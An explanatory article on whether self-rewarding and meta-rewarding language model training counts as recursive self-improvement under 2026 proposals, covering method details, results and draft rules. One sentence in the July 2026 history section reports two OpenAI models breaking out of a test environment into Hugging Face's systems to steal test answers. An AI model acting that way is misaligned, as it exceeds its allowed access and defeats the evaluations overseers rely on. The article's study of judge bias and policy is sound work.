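# Whether models trained on their own judgments count as recursive self-improvement under proposed AI restrictions

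## Training on a model's own judgments and the rules that might cover it

Training on a model's own judgments is a family of methods in which a language model decides which of its answers count as good and learns from those decisions. In 2026, politicians, campaigners and AI companies began to propose limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Whether these methods count as RSI depends on the definition, and the people discussing the limits do not share one. In its loosest sense, RSI means AI improving AI in a loop where each version is better at making the next. At first sight, a model that learns from its own grades appears to fit that description.

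### Weights, rewards and judges

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training changes these numbers. Most of the change happens early, when a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. The resulting model can continue a document but is not very good at answering questions, so developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on chosen material such as requests paired with good replies.

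Good replies are expensive to write, and people generally find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. In the usual next step, therefore, people rank several answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives each answer a number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like it. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

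*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, identifies two weaknesses in the standard approach. Human preference data is limited in amount and quality, and the reward model's weights are frozen before the main training begins, so its judgments don't improve as the language model does.

A judge does the same job as a reward model, but it is an ordinary language model instructed to score an answer to a request using a marking scheme and justify the score. The scheme that Yuan and colleagues wrote awards up to five points, the first for relevance and the fifth for an expert answer that fits the request closely. Since marking is a writing task, any sufficiently capable language model can do it, including the one being trained.

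Self-rewarding training makes use of that last possibility. Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples that they drew from answers people had written and ranked. The model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new requests and scored every answer itself. The researchers took the best and the worst answer to each request as a pair, trained the model to favour the better one, and so obtained the next version, which went through the same round again. Over the rounds the model answered better. It also graded better, in the sense that its scores agreed more closely with human rankings, and so it could supply the next round with better training data than it had supplied to the last. (In meta-rewarding training, a later variant, the model grades its own grading as well.)

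### From Good's argument to the summer of 2026

People thought such a loop might matter a great deal long before language models existed. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, since designing machines is one of the things clever people do. It could build a machine cleverer than itself, that machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who made it a central concern of AI alignment research in the 2000s and 2010s.

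In the feedback loop Good described, each machine improves the next by working out how to build it. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues also has a feedback loop, but people did all the design. They chose the starting model, wrote the marking scheme, fixed the number of answers and ended the experiment after the third version. Only judgments about answers passed from one version to the next.

For decades the argument had little to do with legislation, until AI companies began to publish figures about their own laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident in July in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the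 production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It is a few sentences long, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The 1,224 initial signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the frontier as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone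 to slow down yet.

The statement does not use the words "recursive self-improvement". IFP, a think tank in Washington, finds three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks. None of these claims is about how a model gets its rewards.

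Twenty-two political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This text does not mention RSI either. The call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories.

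The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) into the debate over the leaders' call. A week after the launch, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), welcomed the proposal for an international institution as a first step in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. He added that countries should press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". Brakel credits the demand to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whose statement of 14 September also called on the companies to strengthen their monitoring of model behaviour, as The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reported. Brakel's statement does not define RSI.

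### One term, several meanings

The omission matters because the companies Brakel wants to restrain disagree on what the term means. Some count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI, while others reserve the term for AI that pursues the improvement fully autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by CityNews. The reporters do not say which companies hold which view, but the companies' own publications give some idea.

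Anthropic defines RSI strictly, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says "we are not there yet". OpenAI uses the term both for something already under way and for something it has not achieved. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint for federal law, describes RSI as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and reports early signs of it in existing systems. Three months later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely, and stressed that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

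Journalists' definitions of RSI have drifted in the same way. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) described RSI as systems that can materially accelerate their own development. By August, Axios was using a stricter definition. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined full RSI as the point where AI can repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance, and reported that the industry had not yet reached it. Nolan's definition, in which AI takes over "meaningful parts" of designing and training its successors, falls somewhere between the two.

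If any use of AI feedback to improve a model counts as RSI, then self-rewarding training counts, because the method consists of AI feedback. By that definition Yuan and colleagues had achieved RSI by 2024, but so had nearly everyone else. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, so a kind of RSI has been going on for a while. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes how observers disagree about such work. Some take it as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. A definition this broad covers both possibilities, so it cannot help distinguish between them.

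If RSI requires full autonomy, self-rewarding training is not RSI, because people designed the loop, started it and stopped it. It is unclear whether such training meets Nolan's middle definition. Grading answers is arguably a meaningful part of training a successor but no part of designing one, so the answer depends on whether a system has to do some of both.

Under the broad reading, Brakel's demand is that governments press companies to limit a technique that a university laboratory could run on an openly available model, while under the strict reading there is nothing to limit, because nobody has full RSI. Presumably Brakel means neither. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the same institute, told the Associated Press that the really important thing is that the work gets faster as AI does more of it, and pointed to Anthropic's charts of how much of its research AI carries out. By Anthropic's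 count, Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. Aguirre's concern is automated AI research, which is a matter of degree and may have very little to do with a model marking its own essays.

### Four conditions

Most definitions that matter for policy lie between the extremes because they add requirements. Four requirements recur in bills, campaign proposals and company safety frameworks. The first is autonomy, which means the loop runs with little or no human direction. The second is that the system improves itself by changing its own weights, rather than improving a separate successor or some other model. The third is general capability, which means the model gets better at many kinds of task, not just one. The fourth is sustained gains, which means the improvement continues round after round instead of levelling off.

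A definition may use one or more of these criteria, and self-rewarding training meets some more clearly than others. It clearly changes the weights of the model that does the judging, but Yuan and colleagues saw no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning and expected the method's gains to level off in realistic settings.

### Methods, capabilities and thresholds

The importance of the definition also depends on the type of rule. A ban on a method forbids a way of building AI, regardless of the system it produces. Brakel's demand is closest to this type, though he asks for a limit rather than a prohibition. Under such a ban, the definition determines what is forbidden. If it covers self-rewarding training, it applies equally to a small experiment on an old model and a run at a frontier company, unless the drafters add a minimum size.

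A ban on a capability forbids systems above a certain level of power, however developers build them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, aims for this kind of result, halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Under a pure capability ban, self-rewarding training matters only as one possible way to build a forbidden system. A developer could use it to make a mediocre chatbot more polite without breaking the ban. The difficulty is measurement, since someone has to establish what a model can do, ideally before it is built.

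Under a threshold, a developer must tighten security, notify someone or stop only when a model's measured results cross a set line. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause with one another when a model fails. The leaders' call also uses thresholds, but crossing them would only trigger a meeting of states.

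On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the kind of finding for which its Preparedness Framework prescribes safeguards. It restricted the model to research environments with higher security. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed. Researchers responded to the restriction by shifting most of that computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

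Whether a threshold would catch self-rewarding training depends on what it measures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, would have a federal centre track how far AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill would not ban anything, but a regulator could base a threshold on this measure. A round of self-grading would barely register on it unless the resulting model was better at AI research. The same round would score close to the maximum on a measure of how much of the training signal comes from AI. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory "capability-based" regulation and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, and whoever designs those measures will have to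 choose between these two approaches.

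## How self-rewarding and meta-rewarding training works

To measure how much of a training signal comes from AI, a regulator would have to trace every training input to its source. This is harder for self-rewarding training than the name suggests. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the training drew on human writing, human rankings and two outside models as well as the model's own grades.

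### Teaching the model to answer and to judge

Before starting the loop, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of requests and ranked answers. They used the first set to teach the model to answer requests. It contains 3,200 requests, each paired with the answer that human annotators ranked highest.

The second set trains the model to judge answers. It took more work to build because Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no scores out of five or written justifications. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the first set only and had it write the justifications and scores. They kept only the judgments whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded some of the judgments that gave a four, because the model gave that score so often. This left 1,630 examples for training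 and 541 for testing.

Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first version of the model. The paper counts this as iteration 1, although it used no self-graded answers, so only two of the three iterations involve self-rewarding training.

When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and when it did give a score, it tended to give a four. Answers with equal scores can't be used in the next step, and the first round yielded 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. The model still improved, but by much less.

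### New requests, four answers and a score

Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's own chat version of the same model, wrote the new requests for every round and did not change during the experiment. Yuan and colleagues showed it eight sample requests, six from the human-written set and two model-generated, and it continued the series. Automatic filters then removed requests that were too similar to existing ones, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length. They used a fixed model to save time. In a small test with 30 sets of samples, all three trained versions could also write new requests, though the later two tended to go on to answer them.

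The version in training could write four different answers to each request because a language model chooses each next word partly at random.

Next, the same model received the request, a single answer and the marking scheme. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI judges, calls this pointwise evaluation. In pairwise evaluation, the judge sees two answers and picks one. The marking scheme is additive. An answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for dealing with its basic elements in a useful way, a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for expert quality.

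The judge justifies its total score in up to 100 words and then states it. Because the total can vary between attempts, the model graded every answer three times and the researchers averaged the results.

The wording of the scheme, which people wrote, changed the judge's accuracy by more than all the training that followed. Yuan and colleagues first tried a scheme that described five levels of quality and asked the judge to choose among them. With that scheme, a model fine-tuned on answers alone ranked two answers in the same order as people did only 26.6% of the time. With the additive scheme, the same model did so 65.1% of the time.

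The researchers used the answers with the highest and lowest average scores as the winner and loser of a training pair, and dropped the request if all four answers had the same score. This step assumes that scores rank answers reliably. Li and colleagues warn that they may not, since a judge can give one answer a five and another a four but still pick the second in a side-by-side comparison.

Training improved the model only when it paired better answers with worse ones. Yuan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model to simply imitate its best answers, using 11,254 that had received a perfect score of five. The resulting model was no improvement, winning 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and losing 30%.

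### The training step

The model is trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They designed it to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback by removing the separate reward model. The older method maximises the average reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty equal to $\beta$ times a measure of the distance between the new model and the old one.

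Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the old model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a normalising factor $Z(x)$. Turning the equation around expresses the reward through the model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the request. In a comparison of two answers to the same request it cancels. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between the two rewards to give the probability that someone prefers the first answer. Putting the two together gives the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small:

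$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is a request, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of all such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them.
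- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes the answer $y$ to the request $x$. The $\theta$ stands for its weights, which training changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, whose weights stay fixed. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the model that wrote the answers, which in self-rewarding training is the version at the start of the round.
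- $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $\Delta(y)$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or log-ratio, is zero where the two models agree and positive where training has made an answer more likely.
- $\beta$ is a number that the researchers choose, and it sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

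### One pair, worked through

Suppose the request is to explain why the sky is blue, and the model grades its four answers as follows (the scores are invented).

| Answer | Three gradings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| D | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |

A becomes $y_w$ and C becomes $y_l$. At the start of the round, the model in training is identical to its reference, so both log-ratios are zero. The sigmoid term is therefore $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = \log 2$, about 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whatever its scores.

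Suppose that after some training, the log-ratio of A has risen to +2 and that of C has fallen to −3. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write A, and about a twentieth as likely to write C. The log-ratios differ by 5, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss is now $-\log 0.622$, or about 0.474.

Training raises the probability of A and lowers that of C in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues show that the strength of each step depends on how wrong the model's implied ranking still is. In this example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.378 after the update, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less and less influence.

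The loss uses only the labels "winner" and "loser", not the scores, so a two-point lead counts exactly as much as a lead of a third of a point. The loss also can't detect a wrong label. If C was the better explanation and the judge missed it, training would make the worse answer more likely just as efficiently. Yuan and colleagues used this loss with labels generated by the model, although Rafailov and colleagues wrote it for labels that come from people.

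The researchers still used one outside check, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare that checkpoint's answers to 253 held-out requests with the previous checkpoint's answers. Claude 2 didn't label any training pairs, but its preferences helped determine which weights the researchers kept.

### What two rounds achieved

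Yuan and colleagues measured answer quality mainly with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They measured the model's judging by how often it ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with people | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
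| Fine-tuned on answers only | not reported | 65.1% | not reported |
| First (answers and judging examples) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second (one self-rewarding round) | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third (two self-rewarding rounds) | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, and the second and third versions also beat their predecessors in head-to-head comparisons on a separate set of 256 requests. GPT-4 preferred the second version to the first in 55.5% of cases and the first to the second in 11.7%; the rest were ties. The third version beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%.

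The evidence on judging is weaker, and it matters more for the comparison with RSI because a better judge would make each version better at producing the next. Most of the judge's improvement came before the loop began. Training on judging examples with human rankings raised its agreement with people by 13.6 percentage points, while the two self-rewarding rounds together added 3.0. Some other measures stopped rising in the last round. The judge reproduced the whole human ranking for 14.3% of requests, the same as in the round before, and the share of its perfect fives that people had also ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%. Any improvement during the loop is still surprising, because the self-made training pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is one more instruction to follow, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better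 at judging.

The last column complicates the result because answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to prefer long answers. A model that grades its own work can therefore learn to write longer answers that are no better, and GPT-4 may also reward the extra length in the evaluation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and ranked the versions in the same order. This check helps a little, but they could still see how long each answer was.

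### Grading the grades

Once the loop is running, self-rewarding training never teaches judging directly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, first circulated in July 2024, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider this a major weakness. They argue that if the judge doesn't improve along with the answers, training will soon stop helping, or the model will learn to exploit the judge's quirks. Their remedy is to add a meta-judge. The actor writes answers, the judge scores them, and the meta-judge compares the judge's judgments. The same model plays all three roles, with different instructions for each.

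Wu and colleagues used a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier experiment. They then reused 20,000 of the requests that Llama 2-Chat 70B had written, 5,000 in each of four rounds. The model wrote seven answers to each request and judged every answer eleven times, or about 385,000 judgments a round.

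The actor learns from pairs of answers much as before. For each request, the researchers built pairs of judgments from the answer whose eleven scores varied most, reasoning that the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then received the request, the answer, the marking scheme and two of the judgments. It had to explain which judgment applied the scheme more accurately and name a winner. The model compared each of the 55 possible pairs of judgments twice, in both orders, because AI judges often favour whatever they see first.

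Wu and colleagues corrected for that habit a second time by weighting the wins. If the meta-judge chose the judgment in first position 60% of the time, a win from first position counted 0.4 and a win from second position 0.6. From the weighted results they calculated an Elo score for every judgment, a rating of the kind chess players have. The scores $\varepsilon_m$ and $\varepsilon_n$ of two judgments imply a probability that the first beats the second:

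$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}$$

This is the logistic function again, and a one-point lead means winning about 73% of the time. The calculation finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. It also puts the texts in a single order, which the judge's preferences may not fit. Li and colleagues point out that an AI judge can prefer text A to text B and text B to text C without preferring A to C.

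The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores formed a pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred. DPO trained the model on these pairs together with the pairs of answers, so the model learned to write the kind of judgment it had preferred, including the reasoning and the score. Humans did not rank the judgments at this stage, so the same model determined which ones counted as more accurate.

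### Keeping the answers short

Wu and colleagues changed how the winner and loser are chosen to stop answers from getting longer, as they had in the earlier experiment. They treat answers that score near the top as equally good and pick the shortest as the winner. Among answers that score near the bottom, they pick the longest as the loser. Each of these two bands spans a fraction $\rho$, between 0 and 1, of the distance between the best and worst scores.

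In the blue sky example, the scores run from 2.33 to 4.33. With $\rho = 0.4$, each band is 0.8 points wide. The top band starts at 3.53 and contains A and D, and the bottom band ends at 3.13 and contains B and C. If D is shorter than A and B is longer than C, the model learns to prefer D to B, even though the judge scored A highest and C lowest. With $\rho = 0$, the method uses only the scores.

Researchers set the strength of length control by hand. The preprint *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) lists a value of 0 in the first round, with a 2,500-character limit on winning answers, then 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. In the last round, the researchers compared several values. Answers averaged 2,212 characters without length control and 2,003 with a value of 0.4. The meta-judge also favored long judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning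 judgment was too long.

### What the meta-judge added

For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran self-rewarding training on the same model with the same kind of length control. They measured the results with a version of AlpacaEval 2 that adjusts the win rate for length, and with Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests where GPT-4 again judges the responses.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
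|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

With meta-rewarding training, the model's score rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. The training loop produced only part of this gain, since 3.6 of the 8.5 points on Arena-Hard came from fine-tuning on the judging examples, before the model had trained on any of its own judgments. The meta-judge accounts for an even smaller part. Ordinary self-rewarding training, which has no meta-judge, reached 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and finished 1.8 points behind on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points.

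The gains are also harder to attribute to better judging than the theory suggests. Wu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the model about which of two answers was better, excluding ties. The judge that graded the answers for round 3 agreed with GPT-4 72% of the time under meta-rewarding and 60% under self-rewarding. Yet in that round the self-rewarding model gained 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, while the meta-rewarding model gained only 2.8. In round 4, the model with the better judge did gain more.

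The preprint reports that the meta-rewarding judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% after the fourth. Wu and colleagues think it probably fell because the answers the model writes, and learns to judge, had become less like the human-written answers in the test.

Even so, the model's own judgments gave better results in the first round than those of a larger outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.9% when the model chose the pairs of answers itself and 24.6% when Starling-RM-34B chose them, perhaps because the outside model also favoured longer answers.

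The meta-judge itself went wrong quickly. In the first round, when two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time. In the second round it did so 98% of the time. Where the scores were equal, its preference for the judgment in first position rose from 48% to 88%. The judge duly learned to be generous: its average score climbed from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which leaves little room to tell a good answer from a very good one. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and in the last two the model learned from pairs of answers alone. The method's distinctive step was therefore active for half of the experiment. (Whether such loops can run for longer is a separate question, and later experiments bear on it more directly.)

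### Where the inputs come from

The two schemes draw on people, other models and the model in training as follows.

| Input | Self-rewarding training | Meta-rewarding training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good answers | People | None added, as the starting model could already follow instructions |
| Examples of good judging | Rankings by people, text by a fine-tuned copy of the starting model | The same examples, so rankings by people and text by another model |
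| Marking scheme | People | People |
| New requests | Another fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B | Another fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B |
| Answers | The model itself | The model itself |
| Scores | The model itself | The model itself |
| Comparison of judgments | None | The model itself, in two of four rounds |
| Limits on length | None | People |
| Choice of checkpoint in each round | Another fixed model, Claude 2 | People |
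| Number of rounds | People | People |

Within the loop, the model supplies every label that DPO learns from. People provide the examples and marking scheme before the loop starts, and they choose its settings and stopping points. Outside models also affect the training, though less visibly. One determines what the model practises on, and in the first experiment another helps determine which weights to keep.

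A regulator's estimate of the share of AI feedback would depend heavily on where the counting starts. In the first experiment's two self-rewarding rounds, the model labelled 100% of the pairs. If the regulator also counts the 4,830 seed examples that people wrote or ranked, the 10,906 self-labelled pairs make up about 69% of the total. If it counts the human work that went into Llama-3-8B-Instruct before the second experiment, nobody outside Meta could calculate the share.

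### The method by 2026

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) classify both schemes as iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh answers. By 2026 researchers had kept the basic idea but replaced most of the components. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts self-rewarding training as a baseline for a newer method. In this baseline, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the training step is GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Freezing the judge removes the feature that made the original look like RSI, a judge that is updated along with the model. The theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) replaces written judgments with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that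 the model gives its own answer.

Other researchers have developed methods that revise the grading criteria as the model improves. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) connects these methods with self-rewarding and meta-rewarding training. In *EvoLM* (2026), for instance, a rubric generator learns to write criteria for each question while the judge that applies them stays fixed. Meta-judging is now also used outside training. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) covers both the scheme by Wu and colleagues and systems in which several different models check a judgment.

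In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) object to letting a judge create its own labels because this risks reinforcing its biases. Their system has a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. The system ranks pairs of answers by how it produced them, and the judge learns from these rankings. For example, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's because only the solver has trained to answer well, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. The system is closer to a closed loop than either of the original schemes in that it needs no human-written requests, but it is further from training on a model's own judgments because the judge's labels come from how the answers were produced. The judge also starts out as a reward model that another team had already trained.

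## Whether the loop runs without humans

Humans can be absent from a training loop in three ways, and rules based on autonomy rarely specify which one applies. A loop is autonomous in grading if no person labels the individual answers, in approval if no person decides after each round whether the new version advances to the next, and in direction if no person decides what to train, how to train it and when to stop. A chess program that learns by playing against itself is autonomous in grading, since the rules of chess determine who won, but not in direction, since a person chose the game and how long to train.

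In self-rewarding training, grading runs without humans almost by definition. People wrote the marking scheme for Yuan and colleagues' model, but they labelled none of the answers it produced inside the loop.

Whether the loop runs without human approval depends on how the researchers set it up. Each round takes in a set of weights and a batch of requests and produces the new weights that the next round needs, so a short script could run many rounds unattended. Yuan and colleagues had Claude 2 choose the checkpoint, a decision a person could have made. Wu and colleagues were more involved. In the last round, for instance, they compared several strengths of length control and picked one.

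As published, neither method sets its own direction, because people designed the experiments and ended them. Such decisions can matter a lot. In the meta-rewarding experiment, Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after the second round, when the meta-judge already favoured high scores almost automatically. The loop had no way to make that decision, and a script set to continue would have kept training the judge on those preferences.

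### Khanna's bill

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wants to ban AI that "is able to improve itself and exceed human capability". The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quoted this demand in mid-September 2026, and two weeks later he announced the Human Control Over AI Act. The act was still only a plan on 18 November, when the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described it based on news reports.

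There is no official text to interpret. Khanna summarized the proposed ban for CNBC, and two outlets that retell CNBC's story differ on whether its conditions are joined by "or" or "and". According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the ban would apply to models that engage in recursive self-improvement *or* that rewrite, "on their own", their central goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Common Dreams describes a ban on AI that can improve itself *and* modify its objectives without human input. In both versions, the ban lasts only until federal safeguards exist.

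If the conditions are joined by "or", self-improvement alone is enough to trigger the ban. The phrase "on their own" then seems to apply only to changing objectives and controls, so the ban might cover recursive self-improvement that people closely supervise. Whether self-rewarding training is legal would depend entirely on what "recursively self-improve" means.

With "and", the model must also modify its objectives, and it is unclear whether self-rewarding training does this. On the narrow reading, the objective is to write answers that do well under the marking scheme, which never changes. But the judge that interprets the scheme changes every round, and nobody approves its new standards. Wu and colleagues' judge became more generous under the same wording. Someone who wanted the ban to apply could make a strained but not absurd argument that this modifies the objective without human input.

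"Without human input" is also ambiguous. If it means no input at any point, no existing system qualifies, because a person at least had to start it. If it means no input into the step that produces the improvement, self-rewarding training qualifies whenever the model grades an answer. The word "capable" could widen the ban further, because any model that can follow a marking scheme can grade answers for its own training. Even Llama 2 70B, an old model by 2026 standards, did so. On that reading, the ban would cover almost every chatbot, including those that nobody has trained on their own judgments.

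Khanna probably doesn't mean to include self-rewarding training. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he describes recursive self-improving AI as "AI that can train itself", without human trainers. That fits a self-rewarding loop once it is running, but he also says that nobody has the capability yet, and self-rewarding training has existed since 2024. He therefore probably means AI that takes over the whole training process. However, an agency or a court would start from the text of the restriction, and if that resembles either press version, it could still be read to cover self-rewarding training.

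### The Beijing red line and Bengio's ban

An older proposal is more specific about what people must contribute. In March 2024, two months after Yuan and colleagues first circulated their paper, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a set of red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The statement is not binding, but its signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

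As published, self-rewarding training has both human approval and human assistance, because researchers decided to run it and supplied the code, the computers and the human-written inputs. It is unclear how much a single approval covers. A scripted loop of fifty rounds is allowed if permission for the whole run covers every improvement within it. If each improvement needs its own approval, the script breaks the rule in the second round, when a version that no person has approved starts to grade the answers used to train its successor.

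The word "able", however, broadens the red line, because a system that can improve itself breaches it even before it has improved anything. A language model on its own can't do this, since it only produces text when a program runs it, and a different program changes its weights. Llama 2, for example, could not have started a training run. An AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as running code, might be able to start one if it had access to a company's training software and computing cluster, and it would then breach the red line.

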